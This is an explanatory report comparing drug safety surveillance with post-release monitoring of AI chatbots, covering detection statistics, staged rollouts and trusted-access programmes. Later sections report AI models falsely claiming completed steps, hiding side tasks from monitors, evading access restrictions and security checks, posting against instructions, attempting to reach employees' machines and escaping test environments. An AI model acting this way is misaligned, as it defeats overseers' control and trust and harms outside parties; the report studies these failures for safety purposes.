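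Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 newly marketed drugs with many Yellow Card reports, and it produced 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, and 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating. The remaining 17%, about 82 signals, needed further evaluation. It is reassuring that the method found known reactions, as a useful method should, but the test could not show how many real harms it missed.

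According to *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio*, the PRR does not estimate how much a drug raises anyone's risk. It can also change without any change in patients' health. If a news story about the new drug prompted 400 extra reports of nausea, liver injury would fall to 12 of 800 reports, or 1.5%. The PRR would drop to 1.5 and the signal would disappear, even though just as many people had liver injuries.

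### Searching medical records for harm

In active surveillance, researchers look for harm instead of waiting for reports. The FDA's main tool for this is Sentinel, which Congress ordered the agency to develop in 2007. Insurers and health systems keep their own patient records but arrange them in a common format. The FDA sends them all the same query, such as how many people filled a first prescription for a certain drug and how many of them had a stroke within a year. Each organisation runs the query on its own computers and returns summary results. Because the records include people who came to no harm, the FDA can calculate rates of harm and compare similar patients on different drugs.

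After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, doctors sent in far more reports of serious bleeding than they did for the older drug warfarin. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) describes how FDA staff used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users of the two drugs and found that bleeding was no more common with dabigatran. Doctors had probably reported bleeding more often with dabigatran because the drug was new, while they already knew that warfarin caused bleeding.

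Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) used a similar comparison to measure under-reporting in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*. They compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions that an active study found per 10,000 doses used. Active surveillance also misses some harms. For example, insurance records contain diagnoses and prescriptions, so they largely miss harms for which patients never see a doctor.

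### Vioxx

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller designed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. The FDA approved it in May 1999. The first strong sign of trouble came from VIGOR, a trial Merck ran to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues published the results in November 2000. Among 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, those on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach and bowel problems as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. But 0.4% of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

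Merck's explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. But naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin, which doctors prescribe to prevent them. In April 2002 the FDA added information about the heart risk to the label, and Merck kept selling the drug.

APPROVe, a trial of whether Vioxx prevented new bowel polyps, settled the question. The 2,586 participants had all had polyps before, and they took either Vioxx or a placebo. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported 46 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events in the Vioxx group and 26 in the placebo group. The yearly rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients, or about seven extra events a year for every thousand people taking the drug. The trial's outside monitoring board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck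 withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, more than five years after approval.

Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) estimated that Vioxx caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. They applied the increased risk found in trials to national prescription numbers, so the total depends on how likely patients were to have heart trouble without the drug. Even the lower figure is large, yet a doctor with a few dozen patients could not have noticed the extra risk.

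Spontaneous reports were poorly suited to finding this harm. They work best for an unusual illness that appears soon after the first dose. Many people with arthritis are old, and old people often have heart attacks, so few doctors would have suspected a painkiller. To detect a modest rise in a common illness, researchers need a comparison group, which they had by November 2000. The delay after that came from how Merck and the FDA interpreted and acted on the evidence.

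### How often problems appear later, and what regulators do about them

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and FDA safety communications. During a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 drugs (32%) had at least one such event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

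A safety event doesn't mean that the FDA should have refused the drug. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, and a new warning may mean that surveillance worked. Drugs that the FDA approved close to its own deadline had events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs, and those it approved early, on preliminary evidence, had them at 2.2 times the rate. Deadline pressure could explain the first result, although difficult applications may also take longer to review and carry more risk. The highest ratio, 3.8, was for psychiatric drugs.

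Regulators have several options between doing nothing and withdrawing a drug:

- They can publish a notice that they are investigating a possible risk.
- They can add a warning to the label, or strengthen it to a boxed warning.
- They can require the company to carry out a further study. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of the 110 new drugs approved from 2009 to 2012 came with at least one such requirement from the start.
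- They can restrict distribution. US pharmacies may dispense thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, only under a programme that registers prescribers and patients and requires pregnancy tests.

The milder measures are far more common. Of 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020, 33 later gained new warnings and six gained boxed warnings, while companies withdrew two for safety reasons, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. Regulators also tend to escalate gradually. In *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies*, 14 of 19 new boxed warnings followed a milder warning about the same risk, typically by more than three years. Starting with a mild measure lets a regulator act on weak evidence, but it can also delay a stronger measure, as the Vioxx label shows.

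### Proposals to treat chatbots like drugs

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed FDA-style oversight of general-purpose AI models in *Safe before sale* (2023). Developers would have to show that a model was safe before release, and regulators would keep monitoring it afterwards. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested a therapy chatbot, Therabot, in the way drugs are tested. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use Therabot or join a waiting list. Staff watched the conversations and could step in. The trial had a defined group of patients, a fixed period of use and accepted scales for measuring symptoms. General-purpose chatbots have none of these, and companies change them while people are using them.

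Recent proposals therefore pay more attention to what happens after release. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis, suggests adapting the Yellow Card scheme to collect reports of mental health harms linked to AI. Users and families could also report harmful behaviour to developers, and secure conversation logs could help investigators after an incident, as an aircraft's flight recorder does. The paper calls for regulators to make this surveillance mandatory. Existing laws on reporting AI incidents partly overlap with these proposals, but they mostly cover larger disasters.

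Such a scheme would have the same weaknesses as drug reporting. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2025) warns that monitoring of medical language models already has two of them, because it relies on clinicians to report voluntarily and cannot track "off-label" use, meaning use for purposes or patients that regulators never approved. A general chatbot has no approved purpose, so a regulator could not easily say which benefits justify a given risk.

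**A chatbot keeps changing.** A drug is a fixed substance, so reports from 2026 and 2030 concern the same thing. If a drug has a safety event, the first typically comes after 4.2 years. At GPT-4o's pace of five major updates a year, a chatbot would go through about 21 in that time. Users would be using another version by the time reports had accumulated.

One option is to attach the chatbot's version to each report. Users can't be expected to know which snapshot, system prompt and classifiers they were using, but the operator can log all of them. Regulators already ask for batch numbers in reports about biological medicines, because these medicines vary with manufacturing. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring a model's capabilities, such as summarising, instead of treating each use as a separate product. A record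 organised by capability could continue from one version to the next. The FDA now also lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI obtain approval in advance for a described set of updates.

A popular chatbot may also have more users in a week than most medicines have in a decade, so a harm that appears within days could produce reports quickly. The objection still largely applies to harms that take a year to develop, such as a gradual loss of friendships, because having more users does not make them appear sooner.

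**There is no agreed way to classify the harms of AI chatbots.** Drug regulators use a shared medical dictionary, so a report of liver injury in Spain lands in the same category as one in Japan. Without shared categories, it is unclear what the cells of a two-by-two table count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have produced a growing number of classifications of AI harms, while frameworks for anticipating misuse remain immature. "AI psychosis", for example, is a disputed category.

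This problem looks easier to solve. Psychosis, self-harm and suicide attempts already have medical codes, and a reporting form could use them and add a question about chatbot use. The Yellow Card scheme also ran for about 30 years before regulators agreed on their international dictionary. Harms outside medicine, such as a ruined marriage or a bad investment, would still need new categories.

Disproportionality analysis would be harder to apply to chatbots, even if every report were coded perfectly. It compares reports about one drug with reports about thousands of unrelated ones, but only a few companies run widely used chatbots, and they train them in similar ways. If delusions made up 5% of the reports about every chatbot, each would have a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of exactly 1, and the method would find nothing. It could show that one chatbot, or one version, was worse than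 the others, but not that they were all harmful.

**Chatbot companies hold the data.** Drug companies must pass serious reports to regulators, and insurers and hospitals hold the medical records that Sentinel searches. A chatbot's operator keeps the conversations and decides what to publish about them. Its data are better than any drug regulator's in one respect, because it knows how many people used each version and for how long. But it rarely learns what happened to them afterwards. A hospital may know that a patient became psychotic, but not that the patient spent the previous month talking to a chatbot for ten hours a day.

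A system modelled on Sentinel could in principle connect chatbot records with medical records. Operators and health services would keep their own records, answer the same approved queries and return only totals. Someone would first have to match chatbot accounts to patients, which would be difficult because many people use false names or shared accounts. Many would also object to having their conversations linked to their medical records, even if no official ever read them. A smaller study of volunteers who agreed to the link would avoid much of this difficulty, but it would miss people who are unwell and unwilling to take part.

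## How many users does it take to notice a rare harm?

A chatbot's operator knows how many people have used each version, so it can calculate how rare a harm must be to go unnoticed among a given number of users. The calculation is short, but it depends on assumptions that often fail for chatbots.

### Seeing a harm once

Suppose a new version causes a certain harm in a fraction p of conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others. One conversation passes without the harm with probability 1 − p, and n conversations all do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the harm at least once is therefore

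1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations, an operator that watches 100,000 conversations has a 63% chance of seeing it. The chance is below 10% at 10,000 conversations and reaches 95% at about 300,000.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of harm when none has been observed. If n conversations produce no harm, the highest rate p compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is approximately −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies use it when their trials find no cases of a particular side effect, according to Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which is why *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards* gives a range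 of 3,000 to 5,000 patients for ruling out a risk of one in 1,000.

All this assumes that somebody recognises the harm when it happens. If the operator's detector catches a share s of cases, the number of conversations needed rises from 3/p to 3/(s × p). If it misses half the cases, for example, the operator needs 600,000 conversations instead of 300,000. If the operator relied on complaints, and users reported 6% of problems, the median rate for drugs, it would need 5 million. If s is zero, no number of conversations is enough. OpenAI was close to that position in April 2025, when none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy.

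One sighting is also rarely enough, because a single odd reply looks like a fluke. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on OpenAI's replay method, used a stricter standard in its search of GPT-5.4's live traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. It assumed that the automated audit would find any kind that occurred at least ten times, and it allowed for up to ten such kinds. With about 700,000 replies, the audit should then catch anything more frequent than about one in 35,000, whereas the rule of three would have given one in 233,000. The audit found nothing new, but this rules out new misbehaviour above the one-in-35,000 rate only if the audit does detect everything that happens ten times.

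### Noticing that a harm has become more common

Many of the worst outcomes occur among chatbot users whatever the model does. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* points out that emotional distress exists in every society, so some ChatGPT conversations will involve it. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reported the company's October 2025 estimates that 0.07% of active users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning. At that rate, a cohort of 10,000 users would include about 15 who showed signs of suicidal planning, even if the new version were perfectly safe. The operator needs a control group to tell whether the new version has raised that number to, say, 20.

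Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the size of each group. For rare events it simplifies to

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

For a rise from 1.0 to 1.5 cases per thousand users, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0025 / 0.0005², or about 78,000 users in each group. The control group would have about 78 cases and the new version's group about 118. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between these counts by about 14, the square root of their sum. The test flags a rise when the difference exceeds 1.96 × 14, or about 27. If the expected difference is 39, the observed difference will exceed 27 about four times in five.

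Detecting a doubling in a harm's rate, from 1 in 100,000 users to 2 in 100,000, takes about 2.4 million users per group, because even groups of that size would have only about 24 and 47 cases. The number of users needed depends mainly on how many cases turn up, so rarer harms require larger groups.

An operator needs fewer users on the new version if the control group is much larger than the cohort, which is easy to arrange when almost everyone is still on the old version. In the first example, about 36,000 users of the new version would then be enough. Repeated checks raise the number again, because the sequential tests that Uber uses require a wider margin than a single planned check.

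Williams and colleagues measured how often successive GPT-5 models produced disallowed content in ChatGPT. The last column below shows the results of applying the simplified formula to their rates, assuming that every reply is independent.

| Release | Content | Old rate per 100,000 replies | New rate | Replies needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 54,000 |
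| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 190,000 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 | 340,000 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Violence | 11.4 | 13.7 | 3.7 million |

A canary big enough to reveal the first change would almost certainly have missed the last.

Small relative changes can still affect many people. If signs of suicidal planning became 10% more common, rising from 0.15% to 0.165% of users, an operator would need about 1.1 million users per group to detect it. At the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI claimed in October 2025, the same change would mean 120,000 more people showing these signs each week. OpenAI could run that test because 1% of its users is 8 million people, but a company with a million users would have too few, even if it gave half of them the new version.

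### When the formulas mislead

**Failures can cluster in a few users.** Suppose a harm affects one user in 10,000 and appears in a tenth of that person's conversations. If everyone talks equally often, the overall rate is again 1 in 100,000 conversations. An operator that monitors one conversation from each of 300,000 people has a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. If the same number of conversations comes from 3,000 people who have 100 each, the chance that the group includes at least one susceptible person is 26%. When a harm depends on the person, operators should count the users they have monitored rather than the conversations.

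Failures also cluster by subject. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave three small models school arithmetic problems, varying the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem, about 82% of the errors by the model gpt-oss-20b came when a certain fraction was 2/7. In another, 86% of the errors by a Qwen model came when one quantity in a recipe was 1, apparently because the model then needlessly converted cups of water into teaspoons. Arithmetic templates are far from ordinary conversation, but harmful replies could plausibly cluster around a language or a medical condition in the same way. If they did, a cohort with few such conversations would make the chatbot look safer than it is, even if the cohort were large.

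**Some harms take weeks to appear.** Drug researchers often measure a trial in patient-years, the number of patients multiplied by the years each is followed. Hammad and colleagues describe a development programme that follows 6,000 patients for six months, or 3,000 patient-years, without a case of liver failure. The rule of three puts the risk below 1 in 1,000 a year. If the normal rate is 1 in 100,000, however, the trial can rule out only an increase of a hundredfold or more. A drug that made liver failure ten times as common would still have about a 74% chance of producing no cases in the trial. Counting in patient-years also assumes that risk is constant over time. This was not true of the hepatitis drug fialuridine, whose liver damage became visible only after about three months. A 48-hour canary would likewise miss harms that take longer to develop, such as emotional dependence.

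The first week after release may be unusual, because people may test a new model with trick questions or use it more than they will later. When Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with reality, they used only days 7 to 21. They also found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to system prompts during those weeks explain an unknown part of this weekly variation. Even so, the variation is another reason to compare a new version with a control group over the same period.

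Drug safety has a similar idea, the Weber effect, in which reports of side effects rise for about two years after a launch and then fall, but the evidence for it is weak. Hammad and colleagues cite a study of 62 drugs that did not find this pattern for most of them. Operators would do better to check their own data for a novelty effect than to assume one and dismiss early complaints.

A staged rollout may miss attackers, because a random cohort contains few of them and they have no reason to reveal a working method before the full release. Attackers can also try again when the model refuses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it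 gave 10,000 sampled answers to each. Harmless-looking changes in wording also shifted the odds of compliance by several orders of magnitude. A low rate of harm among ordinary users is therefore poor evidence about whether an attacker who automates repeated attempts will succeed.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test with no failures can still be informative, because the model may have come close to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures in deployments much larger than their test. They assign each query an elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the bad behaviour in response. A model may refuse a request every time a tester tries it and still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of complying each time.

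The forecast extends the pattern among the riskiest queries. Take an invented example with 1,000 test queries. The riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest 0.1% reach 1 in 1,000, or 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, while the group became ten times more select. Jones and colleagues found that this kind of shrinkage tends to continue at the same pace. The next exponents would be 2.25 and then about 1.69. The worst query in 100,000 should thus draw out the behaviour about 2% of the time, though nothing in the test came near that. (The real method fits a line through the ten riskiest queries. Its justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.)

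To test the method, the researchers had a model write up to 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts based on samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-case probability. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted to all the requests. An underestimate could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

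Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full answers and checked whether they contained useful instructions. The method predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time, and 75% of these predictions were correct.

An estimate that is accurate to within a factor of ten can separate a remote danger from a likely one, but it is too coarse to compare two similar versions. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same population as the real ones. The researchers did not test it against attackers who adapt, or beyond a thousandfold increase in scale, whereas a popular chatbot may receive billions of messages. The clusters that Kim and colleagues found suggest another weakness. If a failure depends on one trigger, and no test query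 contains anything like it, there may be no near misses to extrapolate from.

Several methods from 2026 make failures more frequent during the test, then adjust the estimate to correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, and sample replies from this unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as one-thousandth of a case. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many samples to do the same. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually lack.

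Measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% would take about 10 million ordinary samples, far more than the 300,000 needed to see one case. To reduce the number of samples, Kim and colleagues search for the inputs that cause failures and test those more heavily. Their method needed up to 156 times fewer samples, but only on arithmetic templates, where they could list every possible input.

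*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model behaves in a rare way, using only its replies. The researchers keep the prompts that produced the worst replies, create variations on them, keep the worst of those, and repeat. If each round keeps a tenth, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. As few as 200 queries were enough to estimate how often a model would produce extremely long replies. But the prompts are strings of tokens drawn from an artificial distribution, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

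These estimates are hard to check because the true values are too small to measure directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It finds that distortions in one approach, which models a network's internal activity, mostly led to overestimates.

To estimate harm in real use, an operator needs to know both how likely the model is to fail on a given prompt and how often people send such prompts. The sampling methods mostly address the first question, while OpenAI's replay of past conversations addresses the second. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. But its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall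 than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. OpenAI's earlier summary had put the worst errors at about tenfold. Most of the error came from differences between the test software and the live product, which engineers can fix. Sample size is harder to overcome, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the imbalance.

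### Which harms a small cohort can rule out

If 10,000 people use a new version for two days in a canary release and none shows any sign of a certain harm, the operator can be 95% confident that the harm affects fewer than one user in 3,300 within two days, assuming that the detector works and these people resemble the rest. This is enough to rule out broken tools, replies in the wrong language or, if somebody measures it, widespread flattery. This limit is far too weak for a severe harm, because one in 3,300 of 800 million users is about 240,000 people.

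Adding users lowers that limit and eventually reveals moderate increases in harms that already exist, but it does much less to close the other gaps. The operator has to follow some users for at least six weeks to find a harm that takes six weeks to appear. It also has to recruit people to attack the model if it wants to learn what a determined attacker can do, because even millions of ordinary users might not include one.

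## Who should use a new model first?

A larger cohort lets the operator notice rarer harms. Which harms can appear depends on how those people use the chatbot, so ten thousand programmers would expose different faults than ten thousand lonely teenagers would. Companies usually choose among five groups.

| First users | What they reveal | What they miss | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Faults in long, demanding work, which they can describe in detail | Personal conversations, vulnerable users | The company, and outsiders if the model acts beyond its systems |
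| Opt-in volunteers | Odd behaviour that curious people provoke | People who dislike change or would never sign up | People who chose it, if the company told them what they were choosing |
| Vetted organisations | Performance in expert work, including dangerous subjects | Misuse and most everyday use | The organisations and everyone who relies on them |
| Paying customers | Faults in daily work, and complaints about price and limits | People on free plans | People who may depend on the product for their jobs |
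| A random sample | The ordinary mix of uses | Very rare harms, determined attackers | People who may not know they are in a trial |

An operator can split any of these groups at random between the old and new versions, but only a random sample of all users gives a result that applies to all users. Volunteers like to experiment, so they are good at provoking strange behaviour, as the preview testers of Microsoft's Bing chatbot did in 2023. Their reactions are less useful for predicting whether an update will upset users who wanted nothing to change.

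### Reviewing a model before staff use it

Staff often use a new model first because the company can record what they do and tell them to stop. In 2025 OpenAI logged all internal use of its most advanced models and kept the records for at least 30 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). By November 2026 it was monitoring every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

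But a faulty model can do more damage when staff use it than it can in an ordinary chat window. An employee's coding agent, which writes and runs software by itself, can often access the company's code and computers. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of internal testing grow as models become more capable.

Companies have therefore begun to check a model before their own staff may use it. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a published report on the model's tests and risks, describes one such review. With earlier models, staff could use a snapshot as soon as the tests run during training looked good enough. This time Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its coding agents for 24 hours and gave access only to a small group of testers. Specialists in alignment, security and the study of models'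 internal workings ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights. Research leaders then reviewed a single recommendation, and staff received the model on 24 February 2026.

The review found no evidence that the model had consistent harmful goals. It did find that the model sometimes claimed to have carried out steps that it had not, and that it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing. The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only during monitored staff use. Anthropic explained that its automated tests did not imitate very long sessions well, that a small group of testers could not cover the variety of work that staff do, and that,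 because of the deadline, testers tended to look for blatant failures.

The rates that Anthropic measured later suggest that a 24-hour review was bound to be too short. Attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%, or one in 500,000. By the rule of three, a tester would need at least 1.5 million outputs for a 95% chance of seeing one dishonest example. The attempts to get around restrictions were also most common when the model lacked access it needed or when an outage blocked its work, and a clean test environment may not reproduce either condition. Anthropic's next model of this class also worked on a genomics project for more than a week, largely by itself, and a 24-hour review could not have covered even one session of that length.

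Anthropic plans to repeat the review, with rehearsals on earlier snapshots and more tests inside the tools staff use. That seems right, since a day's delay does little harm and the review would catch a blatant fault. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during development for any model rated "Critical", even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for a structured safety document even earlier, before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

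Outside researchers may be less inclined than employees to overlook a fault. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work on its premises, as described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

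### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026 OpenAI published a full account of a problem it discovered when a limited number of staff used a model under monitoring. OpenAI had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods, and in May it had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When a restriction blocked earlier models, they usually stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's existing tests had not shown this because it had built them for models that work for shorter periods.

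During an internal evaluation, the model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on Slack. The contest's instructions were to post results publicly, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then posted its method. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other entrants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it.

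In another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security check stopped it, it disguised what it was doing and continued. It said so openly in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately was no longer enough, because every step could look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

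OpenAI paused staff access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained the model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reads the whole session, pauses it if the model seems to be evading a restriction, and prompts the user to review it. Staff also got better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

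Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried, without good reason, to connect to other employees' machines and failed. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop. The low rating seems too lenient for this second case, since the command failed only because it timed out.

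The replay was also an easy test in one respect, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these incidents. It could show that the company had dealt with known faults, but it was much weaker evidence about new ones. OpenAI published no counts, and a replayed model does not always repeat what it did before. OpenAI then resumed limited access. By the time it published its account, several weeks had passed without a serious evasion of the safeguards, and engineers were tuning the monitor to interrupt less often.

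This is a good example of a staged rollout working, because a small group used the model under monitoring and the company stopped to make changes before widening access. But the harm still spread outside the company. The contest entry reached the public, and in a separate incident disclosed that July, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An internal stage limits the number of users, which protects less when the model can act on outside systems by itself.

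### Trusted access in 2026

Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to outside organisations, many of which had been using it for several weeks when the company announced the programme on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. The programme gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix such flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and said it did not plan to release the model generally.

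The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start before attackers obtained similar tools. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought it sounded necessary in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026). By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, each of which had to meet security requirements before gaining access. Organisations were now finding flaws faster than they could verify, report and repair them, so the value of the head start depends on how quickly they do that work.

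In the same announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had developed them yet. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said the model's safeguards were robust enough. Anthropic had been improving its safeguards for months and may have been close to finishing, but it did not explain in its announcements what changed that week.

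The safeguards were deliberately broad and sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to investigate attacks. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that defeats the safeguards across many tasks, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Members of Project Glasswing received Claude Mythos 5, the version without the cybersecurity safeguards. By October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access.

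Governments have also begun to influence who gets new models first. In June, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*).

Customers reacted badly to the staged rollout of OpenAI's next large release, GPT-6 Astra. After a delay for safety work, OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its cybersecurity access programme. Subscribers and developers would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions first, followed by more Daybreak members.

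Paying users had expected to get the model immediately. Altman apologised for a "messy rollout" within hours, according to The Verge's *Sam Altman apologizes for ‘messy’ GPT-6 Astra rollout*. OpenAI compensated paid users with one extra reset of their usage limits for each day they waited, the technology site Notebookcheck reported. Willison did not have access either, so he had to rely on other people's test scores when he wrote about the launch.

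Some of this was a failure of communication. OpenAI had announced the start of "the AGI era" to people who could not yet use the product and given them no date. The reasons for the order of access were also mixed. OpenAI cited Astra's cybersecurity abilities, but a spokesperson also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. If capacity was the main reason subscribers had to wait, OpenAI should have said so plainly, because people who believe a delay is for their safety may assume that somebody is testing the version they will get.

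### Can security firms stand in for ordinary users?

Vetted organisations are a poor substitute for the public in most respects, but they can find some of the same faults. A model that ignores instructions during long tasks may do so for a bank's engineers as well as for a student, and the engineers will probably notice sooner. Vetted organisations are also the right ones to judge whether a model is dangerous in their own field.

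Early users' experience may not show how a model will behave with the public, most obviously because the two groups do different work. Anthropic tested how Mythos Preview handles ordinary conversation, including users' wellbeing and political bias, but put the results in an appendix because so few people would use the model. That was sensible for a tool that finds software flaws, but months of finding flaws reveal little about how the model handles ordinary conversation.

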